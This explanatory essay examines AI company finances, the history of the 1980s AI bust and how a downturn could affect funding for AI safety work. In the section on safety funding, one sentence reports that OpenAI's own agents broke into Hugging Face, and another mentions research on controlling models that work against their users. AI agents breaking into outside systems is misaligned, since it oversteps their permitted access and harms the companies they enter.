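Anthropic records the full $100 because it sets the price and provides the service. 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* that in 2025 Anthropic made 47 percent of its sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon's and Google's clouds. It paid them $351 million in fees, about 8 percent of its total revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. OpenAI has complained that recording the full amount inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. At the 2025 proportions, the fees would come to about $2.5 billion on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, so the complaint is roughly accurate, though the accounting is legitimate. The accounting method matters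 more for OpenAI, whose partners keep $20 billion of every $70 billion its customers pay, if the Axios account is right.

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
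|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Sales through partners | Counts its own share | Counts the full price |
| Adjusted operating result | $10.9 billion loss | About $1.8 billion profit |
| Result with fewer adjustments | $13.5 billion operating loss | $23.3 billion net loss |

The last row looks far worse for Anthropic than it should. Sacra notes that $21.9 billion of the net loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing, which cost no cash. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a $100 note can become shares now worth $300, the company has to record a $200 loss only because its shares went up. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year.

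The adjusted figures have the opposite fault. Anthropic's figure leaves out some charitable donations and the shares it gives employees, which dilute existing shareholders. Each company chooses its own adjustments, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is too wide for accounting differences to explain. OpenAI spent roughly $2.09 for each dollar of revenue in the quarter, and it expects to use $45 billion of cash this year. It reportedly has $130 billion, enough to continue at that rate for almost three years.

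### Following Amazon's money

Amazon and Anthropic have one of the largest circular financing arrangements in the industry. InterCapital gives the main terms, which work like this:

1. Amazon buys shares in Anthropic. It had already invested $8 billion, and in April 2026 it committed up to $25 billion more. It paid $5 billion of that at once, and the rest depends on Anthropic reaching certain milestones.
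2. Anthropic promises to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.
3. As Anthropic pays its bills, Amazon records the payments as cloud revenue.
4. Anthropic uses the computers to train and run its Claude models. Amazon sells access to Claude to its own cloud customers, collects their payments and keeps a fee.
5. Anthropic's growing sales persuade other investors to pay more for its shares, and Amazon can record a gain on the shares it already holds. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a company filing, apparently Amazon's, that shows a gain of about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026.
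6. The higher share price makes it easier for Anthropic to raise more money, some of which it spends on Amazon's cloud.

Sales figures can mislead when a supplier funds its own customer. Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the supplier's computing power. If providing that power costs $6 billion, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales and a $4 billion profit. In fact it has exchanged computing that cost it $6 billion for shares in the AI company. If the shares become worthless, it has lost $6 billion.

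Amazon's deal is less circular than that. Amazon has committed at most $33 billion to Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than three times that amount with Amazon. At least two thirds of the money must therefore come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. A supplier can also have good reasons to finance a customer, such as confidence in the customer's product or a wish to get its own chips into use.

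The arrangement raises more doubt about Amazon's cloud revenue than about Anthropic's. DARPA's subsidies increased the sales of Thinking Machines, which DARPA supported but didn't own. Amazon's investment in Anthropic comes back as Amazon's own sales. Amazon's investors can't easily see how much comes back, because its reports include Anthropic's purchases only in larger totals, as capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

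The evidence so far is reassuring for Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used only about $10 billion of its investors' money. Customers have paid for the rest of its spending.

Anthropic has promised to spend much more than it has spent so far. Kahn puts its commitments to buy cloud computing at $475 billion or more, much of it payable whether or not Anthropic needs the capacity. Its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases by June 2026, and many can cut their use or leave at short notice. Anthropic has therefore promised its suppliers about 44 times as much as its customers have promised it. If its growth slowed sharply, it might have to pay its largest backers with investors' money after all.

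Those backers have several roles. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest revenue counterparties. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, finds that Anthropic has committed to buy at least $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which resell its models. Nvidia is also a shareholder (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its non-voting shares are held mainly by "strategic business partners". That limits the partners' formal control, but those that supply scarce computing power can still influence the company.

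### How much comes from independent customers

Nobody outside the companies can establish what share of their revenue comes from independent customers. Amazon and Google handled the sales behind 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but most of that money presumably came from ordinary businesses buying through the two clouds, so the figure does not measure Anthropic's dependence on them. DARPA, by contrast, had often covered the price of Thinking Machines' computers.

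Anthropic has many real customers. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that by early April more than 1,000 businesses were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year. That implies a combined minimum of only $1 billion a year, a small part of Anthropic's total revenue, but it shows far broader demand than Thinking Machines had, with a dozen or so commercial sales in its entire history.

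Anthropic's prices also seem to cover the direct cost of its service. Kahn puts the cost of running its models for customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Most of its computing bill was for developing new models. DARPA let customers have a $5 million computer for a fraction of that amount, so their purchases were much weaker evidence of demand.

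OpenAI's millions of individual subscribers are independent customers in that they pay with their own money. But OpenAI runs at a loss, so investors are paying for much of what it does. The published figures don't separate the cost of serving those subscribers from the cost of research, so they can't show whether the subscriptions would be profitable on their own.

The hardest customers to classify are other AI start-ups. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, repeats some investors' guess that they are the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If so, one is a start-up that has raised money from investors, and the other belongs to Microsoft, an Anthropic shareholder. Both also offer rival models, so they could move their spending quickly.

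A start-up like that may have plenty of paying users, so that its purchases reflect their demand. Or it may be spending its investors' money to attract users with low prices. Anthropic's accounts would look the same either way, just as Thinking Machines' accounts looked the same whether a university paid with grant money or its own. In a downturn, investors would probably stop funding many such start-ups at once, and the AI companies would lose those customers just when they most needed the revenue.

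## What the busts did to research, careers and public trust

A fall in AI companies' revenue would hurt their shareholders first, but it could also end research that had little to do with those companies. Drew McDermott raised this worry at the 1984 conference of American AI researchers, in a panel discussion published in full as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). His worst case was specific enough to check, and he set it five years ahead, so the fairest test is how things stood in 1989.

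### McDermott's worst case

| What he imagined | Position in 1989 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as its vehicles fail to drive | DARPA had cancelled the vehicle, but the programme continued | It turned to fast scientific computing and ended in 1993 |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere, and Japan's government leaves computing at once | The project was starting its final stage | It missed its main goals, but MITI started another ten-year computing programme |
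| Every start-up fails | LMI had gone bankrupt and Teknowledge had merged, but most of the other leading firms were still trading | Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993, and the rest eventually closed or sold up |
| Texas Instruments and other large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments still sold Lisp machines | It stopped in 1991 |
| Nobody can get money for AI | DARPA's computing office had cut AI and robotics by about a third in two years | DARPA restored some of the money for 1991 |
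| Researchers rename their projects | A draft DARPA plan put machine intelligence under "software" | Companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic" |

McDermott was most accurate about the start-ups and the renaming, though both took longer than five years. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's 2024 essay on the slump in Communications of the ACM, describes how rule-based programs stayed in use through the 1990s under new names, including in network security. McDermott was least accurate about money, because AI research shrank but did not stop. Haigh's earlier judgement that McDermott's scenario was coming true by the end of the decade is right about the direction but overstates the extent.

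The other speakers on the panel were mostly calmer than Drew McDermott. Ron Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, correctly expected a shakeout among computer makers and expert-system companies. But he thought government money would last, because programmes are hard to start but tend to continue once they exist. John McDermott, who had built XCON, argued that customers with inflated hopes would simply become better informed. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University made the most accurate prediction about research. He expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink and researchers would return to the difficult problems.

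### DARPA's two rounds of cuts

The first round of cuts, in 1986, came from Congress's effort to reduce the budget deficit and had little to do with AI. A new law imposed automatic cuts on military spending, and because President Reagan protected military pay and the Strategic Defense Initiative, other programmes lost more. Roland and Shiman show that the combined budget of DARPA's computing offices fell from $244.5 million in January 1986 to $169.4 million in July. Within Strategic Computing, the budget for parallel computers fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while AI's fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million.

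| Fiscal year | Original plan for Strategic Computing | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $116 million, including $12 million that Congress reserved for a centre at Syracuse University |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |
| 1990 | $150 million | Less than $100 million |

The second round reflected a judgement about AI by Jacob Schwartz, a New York University mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. He compared the agency's usual method to a swimmer struggling against the current towards a chosen destination. He wanted DARPA to behave like a surfer, who waits for a good wave, and he didn't think AI was one. He said that trying to reach machine intelligence with existing ideas was like trying to row to the moon, and that more rowers wouldn't help.

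The office's planned budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, a cut of about 40 percent after inflation, though final spending may have differed. Meanwhile, funding was recovering for Strategic Computing, the programme DARPA had created to pursue AI. The programme received $132 million in 1988, its highest allocation, although its own annual report gives $115 million.

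Researchers at Carnegie Mellon remembered Schwartz's visit with some bitterness. They had prepared figures on three years of progress in speech recognition, driving and language. After half an hour he told them he saw no improvement, because he "didn't see any new ideas". Edward Feigenbaum, whose field, expert systems, lost the most, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

His decisions were more selective than this story suggests. He cut funding for expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990, but he raised the budgets for speech recognition and Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van, and began to fund neural networks and machine learning. With hindsight these were good choices. Speech recognition had an advantage in any review because its researchers were developing standard tests that let outsiders see whether the programs were improving.

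Schwartz's opinion mattered so much because American AI had few other sources of money. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) finds that DARPA provided the bulk of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s. A professor whose work Schwartz disliked could not easily find another funder as large.

### A vehicle that worked and an assistant that didn't

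DARPA's vehicle could drive itself, unlike the failed vehicles McDermott had imagined. In the summer of 1987 it crossed open country near Denver, choosing a route from a digital map and steering round gullies and bushes. That November it averaged 14 km/h on a road, 4 km/h above its target, and avoided plastic bins in its way.

The next day a panel of officials and researchers met to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that the demonstrations were driving the work. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had to pass a test on a fixed date, so it looked for existing techniques that would work and had little time to try the newer methods that DARPA was paying universities to invent. DARPA dropped the remaining targets and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, at $3 million to $4 million a year. Few wanted it, and many preferred to take recordings from its cameras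 back to their own laboratories.

The army didn't want the vehicle either. One officer, who had misunderstood the project's purpose, objected that a huge, slow, white vehicle would be an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

Carnegie Mellon's van, Navlab, had no such schedule. At first it moved at ten centimetres a second. A successor built on an army truck reached 62 miles an hour on a highway using neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely dismissed. Work on self-driving vehicles survived the cancellation partly because DARPA had paid for a second, cheaper vehicle.

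The Pilot's Associate, a program meant to advise fighter pilots, kept its money but suffered in a way that funding figures don't show. Lockheed's version impressed the air force in March 1988. DARPA, under pressure to show results, then ordered the team to build a finished product with low-risk technology and existing computers. Carl Lizza, an air force captain on the project, said the team had lost the freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail". The final demonstration in 1992 was officially a complete success, but insiders called the project a failure, and no such system was in regular use by the end of the decade.

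### Measuring the slump

Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. The decline exaggerates how many scientists the field lost, because the conferences had become partly trade shows by the mid-1980s and many of the people who stopped coming had presumably been there to buy or sell. Roger Schank, a Yale professor on the 1984 panel, described that year's meeting as a show for venture capitalists.

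By Haigh's count, no one won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for AI from 1995 to 2010. That depends on what qualifies as AI, since Leslie Valiant won the 2010 award partly for a mathematical theory of learning. The award also often comes decades after the work, so it is a poor guide to what researchers were doing at the time. Judea Pearl published his main book on reasoning with probabilities in 1988, just as the slump began, and won in 2011. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 award for work on neural networks, some of it done during the slump. The gap shows that AI had lost prestige, but some of the work that later restored it was already under way.

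Universities changed less than companies did. AI was becoming a standard part of computer science degrees just as the industry collapsed. In 1988 a task force made it one of nine core areas, and a 1991 model curriculum recommended nine hours of AI lectures for every student. Haigh has found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that many established professors left for other subjects. A recommended curriculum doesn't prove what universities taught, but Manchester, where Haigh studied in the early 1990s, had four AI staff and a range of specialised courses.

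The slump was also less widespread than English-language histories imply. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Haigh thinks the field became more interesting once people lost faith in its dominant approach. At MIT, Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of first planning from an internal model of the room, as older robots had. He became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, and the company he founded with his students sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners. Other researchers worked on genetic algorithms, which try many candidate solutions, recombine the best ones and repeat. Some of the new ideas, such as "artificial life", faded after their own short boom. The variety was good for the field, but grants also became harder to get, which left fewer openings for students and young researchers without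 permanent posts.

### Where the people went

Usama Fayyad finished a doctorate in AI in 1991 and later recalled that no company would hire anyone who had worked in the field. This is one person's memory, taken from an anonymous web page, A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen*, but his career is consistent with it. He went to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where he built programs that learned to sort objects in photographs of the sky, and then to Microsoft. He helped found data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases. The main American AI society sponsored the first annual data mining conference in 1995, and by then companies were happy to hire people for the same skills.

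Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in the late 1980s for reasons unrelated to the bust. One was that he objected to American computer scientists working on Reagan's missile defence plan. Canada then became the centre of research on neural networks with many layers. DARPA would probably have been more receptive to him under Schwartz than under its previous managers, but in Toronto he didn't depend on the agency's changing priorities.

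When the MCC consortium began to break up in 1994, Douglas Lenat moved his Cyc project into a private company and continued to add everyday knowledge to it by hand for the rest of his career. Cyc now has 30 million rules. This may be the clearest example of the boom wasting talent, if it did, since programs that learned from text eventually did much of what Lenat had hoped for. The bust didn't cause that waste, but it didn't stop it either.

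Careers like these are a biased sample, because people remember the researchers who became famous and forget those who, for example, gave up a doctorate in 1990 to work for a bank. Nobody seems to have counted how many left the field this way.

The boom had also taken people away from research, because young scientists could earn much more by building products. Schank told the 1984 panel that a DARPA official had complained of having more research money than researchers to spend it on. When the companies failed, some of those scientists became available again. DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees. Most of that training was useful outside expert systems. For example, a knowledge engineer who had learned to question specialists and organise their answers could design ordinary business software.

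### Ideas that outlived the companies

Speech recognition made its main advance with a method that its inventors at IBM didn't call AI. Earlier researchers had tried to give computers the knowledge of grammar and the world that people use to understand a sentence. Fred Jelinek's group instead counted how often one word followed another. A computer may not be able to tell from the sound whether a speaker said "over there" or "over their". In a large collection of text, "there" might follow "over" 200 times in a thousand and "their" only 10 times. If the sound fits "their" slightly better, by 0.6 to 0.4, the program multiplies each word's sound score by its frequency after "over". This gives 0.08 for "there" and 0.006 for "their", so the program picks "there" without knowing what either word means.

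The method needed a great deal of text, which was hard to find before the web. IBM got much of it from 100 million words of legal documents it had typed into computers while defending an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could handle a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. Within about eight years, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in most language research. Consumers could buy usable dictation software by the end of the 1990s.

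Neural network research survived mostly outside the leading AI centres, among psychologists, physicists and electrical engineers. Elaine Rich's 1983 AI textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, and its main competitor, written by the head of MIT's AI laboratory, left them out. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed how to train a network with several layers by working backwards from its errors.

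Back-propagation trains a neural network by adjusting all its weights at once, making larger changes to the weights that affect the output more. For example, a tiny network might multiply an input of 1 by a first weight of 0.5 and then by a second weight of 2, which gives 1 when the correct answer is 2. Raising the first weight by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.02, while raising the second by 0.01 would raise it by only 0.005, so training changes the first weight four times as much. It then repeats the process with the next example. Bell Labs used this method to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 a commercial machine was using the Bell Labs system to read cheques.

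Logic programming left a smaller legacy. In the Fifth Generation's language, a process that needed a number waited until another process supplied it. In the late 1980s Vijay Saraswat and others generalised this into concurrent constraint programming, in which a process waits only until it has enough information to continue. For example, a delivery program that checks whether a lorry will arrive after five o'clock can continue once it receives an arrival window of six to eight, without waiting for the exact time. Related methods for solving problems with many constraints, such as timetables, found wide use in industry.

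The Connection Machine's way of working is now widespread. A modern graphics chip sends the same instruction to a group of processors, makes those that fail a test wait, and adds up results in pairs, much as the Connection Machine did when it counted documents. Programmers had already worked out many of the basic methods on the parallel computers of the 1980s, though the chips' design doesn't come entirely from Thinking Machines, since graphics also involves treating millions of pixels alike.

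### The hardware lottery

Some of these ideas had to wait, and the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker offers one explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. They need huge numbers of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors did slowly, one after another. Researchers later used graphics chips developed for video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did similar work with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips.

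DARPA's turn to high-performance computing fits her argument even better. By the late 1980s the agency had parallel computers that could do arithmetic very fast but few AI programs that could use them, so it kept the computers and applied them to different problems. According to Roland and Shiman, the new programme's "grand challenges", scientific problems that needed enormous amounts of calculation, were chosen to fit machines that already existed. Research on climate and molecules gained while research on reasoning lost, partly because of which hardware happened to work.

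Expert systems don't fit so well. They had Lisp machines and then cheap workstations that, as Good Science Project notes, ran Lisp well enough. Their hardware improved every year, but they still failed because people couldn't keep the rules up to date. The Fifth Generation's engineers likewise designed machines for logic programming, but that didn't make it popular.

Hardware alone doesn't explain the history of neural networks either. Researchers ran them on the Connection Machine and other parallel computers in the late 1980s, and the networks handled small problems. But researchers lacked the enormous collections of labelled pictures and text that the internet later supplied. Statistical speech recognition also needed large amounts of data, and IBM supported it partly to find new uses for its mainframes.

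Hooker's argument explains when ideas succeed better than it explains which ideas deserve to. A good idea that needs a lot of computing power can look like a failure for twenty years, and a funder in 1988 had no reliable way to tell it from a bad one. Funding several cheap lines of research, as Schwartz funded neural networks, is a sensible response.

### Who lost trust

Investors reacted fastest. Once sales of expert systems slumped, hardly anyone wanted to fund an AI start-up, and the term "AI" itself put buyers off. Investors had lost faith in expert systems and the AI label, but they were soon funding companies that used similar techniques to search the web or recommend books.

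Funding agencies took longer to lose confidence. Schank had predicted that large companies would set up AI groups with poorly trained staff, the groups would disappoint, and company presidents would complain to senior Pentagon officials. He therefore thought big business's opinion of AI mattered much more than newspaper coverage. The cuts to Strategic Computing didn't happen that way. The deficit caused the first cuts, and the second came from a scientist who had studied the research and found it weak. Some officials kept their confidence. A planning program that helped to move supplies in the 1991 Gulf War supposedly justified everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing, though Roland and Shiman repeat that claim without a calculation.

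DARPA made it harder to learn from the episode. It published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988, never released its plan for a second phase, and closed the programme on 30 June 1993 without explaining the results to Congress. It had commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but a later head of the computing office withdrew support, reasoning that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman argue that Congress should require a review whenever it pays for research on such a scale. They had reason to resent the loss of support, but their proposal is fair.

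The effect on the general public is the hardest to judge, because no series of opinion polls seems to have tracked trust in AI through the bust. The best evidence from the time is anecdotal. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, told the 1984 panel about a seminar where he had answered questions from people in many occupations. They barely distinguished AI from computers in general. They were enthusiastic about teaching by computer but feared surveillance, losing their jobs and becoming cogs in a machine. Few of them would have noticed when the expert systems market collapsed, since they had never used an expert system.

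Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of *New York Times* articles, starting in 1986, for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Both the amount of coverage and worries about losing control of AI grew sharply after 2009. The coverage shows no sign that the bust turned the newspaper against AI. But its journalists may not share the public's views, and because the articles start at the height of the boom, they can't show what people thought before it.

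People now form opinions from their own experience of AI, and those opinions are often unfavourable. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Many of the fears resemble those of Waldrop's audience. A crash might relieve some of them by slowing the technology down, but it might also confirm other people's suspicion that companies had oversold it. Whether it reduced trust overall would probably depend on whether ordinary savers lost money.

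### How exposed research is now

Researchers have moved to language models very quickly. Senator counted 264 paper titles that mentioned them at the main American AI conference in 2025, up from 72 the year before. But those were less than a tenth of the roughly 3,000 papers the conference accepted in 2025. Although many other papers use language models without saying so in the title, the field is more varied than the growth rate suggests.

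A count of papers can also miss important research. In the 1980s, neural networks had almost vanished from AI textbooks, but enough people in other departments kept working on them for the research to survive. Today's equivalent might be a method that a few physicists or neuroscientists are studying under a name that nobody searches for. That work would be in more danger if those researchers also depended on AI companies for money or computing power.

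Senator notes that researchers have moved from universities to companies, largely because big models need so much equipment. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 41 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to work in industry in 2011, and about 71 percent did in 2022. In the 1990s a tenured professor could keep working through a bad decade on a small budget. But a company can dismiss its researchers quickly, and they would then lose access to both its computers and its unpublished results.

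AI workers laid off in a crash would find new jobs more easily than the Lisp programmers of 1988 did, because far more businesses use their skills. A glut of chips could also help universities. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, renting 64 of Nvidia's H100s for a month costs about $128,000, which is too much for many academic groups. If a crash halved the rent, more of them could afford to try ideas that companies had ignored.

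## What a downturn would do to AI safety work

Safety researchers would also benefit from cheap chips after a crash, but they could lose their salaries. Safety work here means research, testing and oversight meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies employ many of the people who do this work, and donors pay for much of the rest. Some of those donors' fortunes depend on technology shares.

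### Critics and checkers in the 1980s

Hardly anyone in the 1980s worked full time on AI safety in today's sense. The nearest equivalent was Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which began as discussions among staff at Xerox's research centre in California in 1981 and became a formal organisation in 1983. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had helped build the internet's forerunner with DARPA funding. In 1984 Ornstein and two colleagues published a critique of DARPA's Strategic Computing plan. They argued that programs fail in situations their designers didn't foresee, that war is full of such situations, and that the armed forces therefore shouldn't leave critical decisions to computers.

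Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) came through the AI winter intact because its funding didn't depend on sales of expert systems. As the Cold War ended, it turned to privacy, and people from its Washington office helped found the Electronic Privacy Information Center in 1994. CPSR closed in 2013.

David Parnas, a software engineer who advised the US Navy, resigned in June 1985 from a panel on computing for President Reagan's missile defence plan. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a nuclear attack, so nobody could trust it to work the first time. He expected little help from AI, because he thought rules copied from human experts tend to be inconsistent and incomplete. The rest of the panel concluded that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts, and the programme continued.

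These critics had said that AI wouldn't work well enough to be trusted with weapons, and the failure of expert systems made that easier to believe. Today, most people who warn about AI expect it to become extremely capable, so a bust could make them look wrong.

Other researchers built programs to find errors in expert systems. In 1982, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe at Stanford published a checker for the rules of a program that advised on cancer treatment. Such a checker goes through the possible combinations of conditions and looks for any that no rule covers or that lead to contradictory answers. In the car example, rules 3 and 4 cover a loose drive belt and a tight one. If the designers had listed a snapped belt as a third possibility, the checker would have reported that no rule covered it. American researchers began holding workshops on the subject in 1988, after the market for expert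 systems had begun to decline, and Europeans started their own conferences in 1991. The work faded later, as fewer people built expert systems.

A small pressure group, one resignation and a minor research speciality are weak precedents for a field that now spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But they suggest that research on checking a technology lasts about as long as people use it. Language models have so many users that safety researchers would still have something to study after a fall in share prices.

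DARPA's record is a better guide to the financial risk, because a single sceptical official there could make deep cuts to American AI research, and safety work outside AI companies also depends heavily on one funder.

### Who pays for safety work now

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on their own safety teams. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company keeps its research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) in the business because the research has commercial as well as public value. That commercial value should protect some of the work in a slump, since customers want models that follow instructions. Research on dangers that haven't appeared yet is harder to justify commercially, so it would be easier to cut.

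The largest outside funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts it on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be working against their users, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three.

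Most of this money comes from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts other donors' contribution at just over $200 million. Good Ventures therefore supplied roughly four fifths.

Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic. They moved the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to a New York Times report reproduced at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell how much of Coefficient Giving's future budget depends on Anthropic's share price.

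Other donors are much smaller. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $50 million in 2025 to more than 50 projects on AI, nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

Far larger sums may be coming. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund. In October, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicted that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create the world's largest charitable organisations.

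Nobody has said how much of this will go to safety. Anthropic's main example of what its fund might do is help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund can't use its Anthropic shares to pay for lobbying, which rules out one way of pressing for regulation.

Governments are the main funders whose budgets don't depend directly on AI share prices. Britain set up the forerunner of its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million. Even the institute's work is not fully separate from the industry's finances, because Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund the institute launched in 2025.

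| Source of money | Size | Exposure to an AI slump |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' own teams | Mostly unpublished | Direct, through revenue and new investment |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 | Depends on one couple's technology fortune, in proportions they haven't published |
| Longview | Over $50 million in 2025, for several risks | Depends on its donors' investments |
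| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion promised, for any cause | Almost total |
| Anthropic's planned fund | About $75 billion, for any cause | Almost total |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million at its start | Indirect, through tax revenue and politics |

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The main example is Redwood, one of two outside investigators OpenAI brought in after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan's phrase overstates the position so far, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, long before the present boom. It describes the money people expect next much better. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, forecast that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if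 Anthropic and OpenAI both went public.

### How a fall in share prices would reach the researchers

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned of this problem in May 2024, before most of the money arrived. In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (Todd 2024), he estimated from option prices that Nvidia's shares had about a 15 percent chance of falling by more than half within a year. He thought other investments would probably fall at the same time, so donors could lose half their capital.

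The effect on new grants could be even larger. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, of which $6 billion is in AI shares, and spends 5 percent of its wealth each year. It has already promised $300 million of next year's budget to existing grantees. AI shares then halve. In the last column, the foundation's other investments also fall by a fifth.

| | Before | Only AI shares fall | Other investments fall too |
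|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $6.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Other investments | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Total | $10.0 billion | $7.0 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Budget at 5 percent | $500 million | $350 million | $310 million |
| Already promised | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Left for new grants | $200 million | $50 million | $10 million |

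The foundation loses 30 to 38 percent of its wealth, but its money for new grants falls by 75 to 95 percent because it pays its existing grants first. An organisation with a three-year grant would hardly notice at first, while someone trying to start a new one would find very little money available. The foundation could instead spend 8 percent of its remaining $6.2 billion, or $496 million, which is nearly its original budget. A donor who thinks the next few years matter most has good reason to do that.

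Anthropic's founders have much less protection, since nearly everything they have promised is in one company. Many of its employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Weinberg notes in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that large gifts of shares also cost the other shareholders. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts with shares of its own, and in a slump investors might press it to stop.

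Even so, a halving would leave the founders with $56 billion to give away. If they gave 5 percent of that each year and a tenth of the gifts went to safety, safety work would get $280 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2024. So funding might still grow after a crash, but by less. The greater danger is that organisations will have grown expecting the full amount. Coefficient Giving is helping its grantees grow, partly so that they can use the new money when it comes, and encourages some to budget for higher salaries and more computing power. If the money is late, they could end up like Symbolics, with costs that made sense only if the boom continued.

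Safety researchers have already lost one donor suddenly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, and its charitable Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes, closed within days. That collapse involved fraud, for which FTX's founder went to prison. In an ordinary crash, donors would keep much of their wealth and grantees would not fear having to return their grants. Many safety donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that people in the movement had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving's dependence on Good Ventures suggests that they have had limited success in acting on that lesson.

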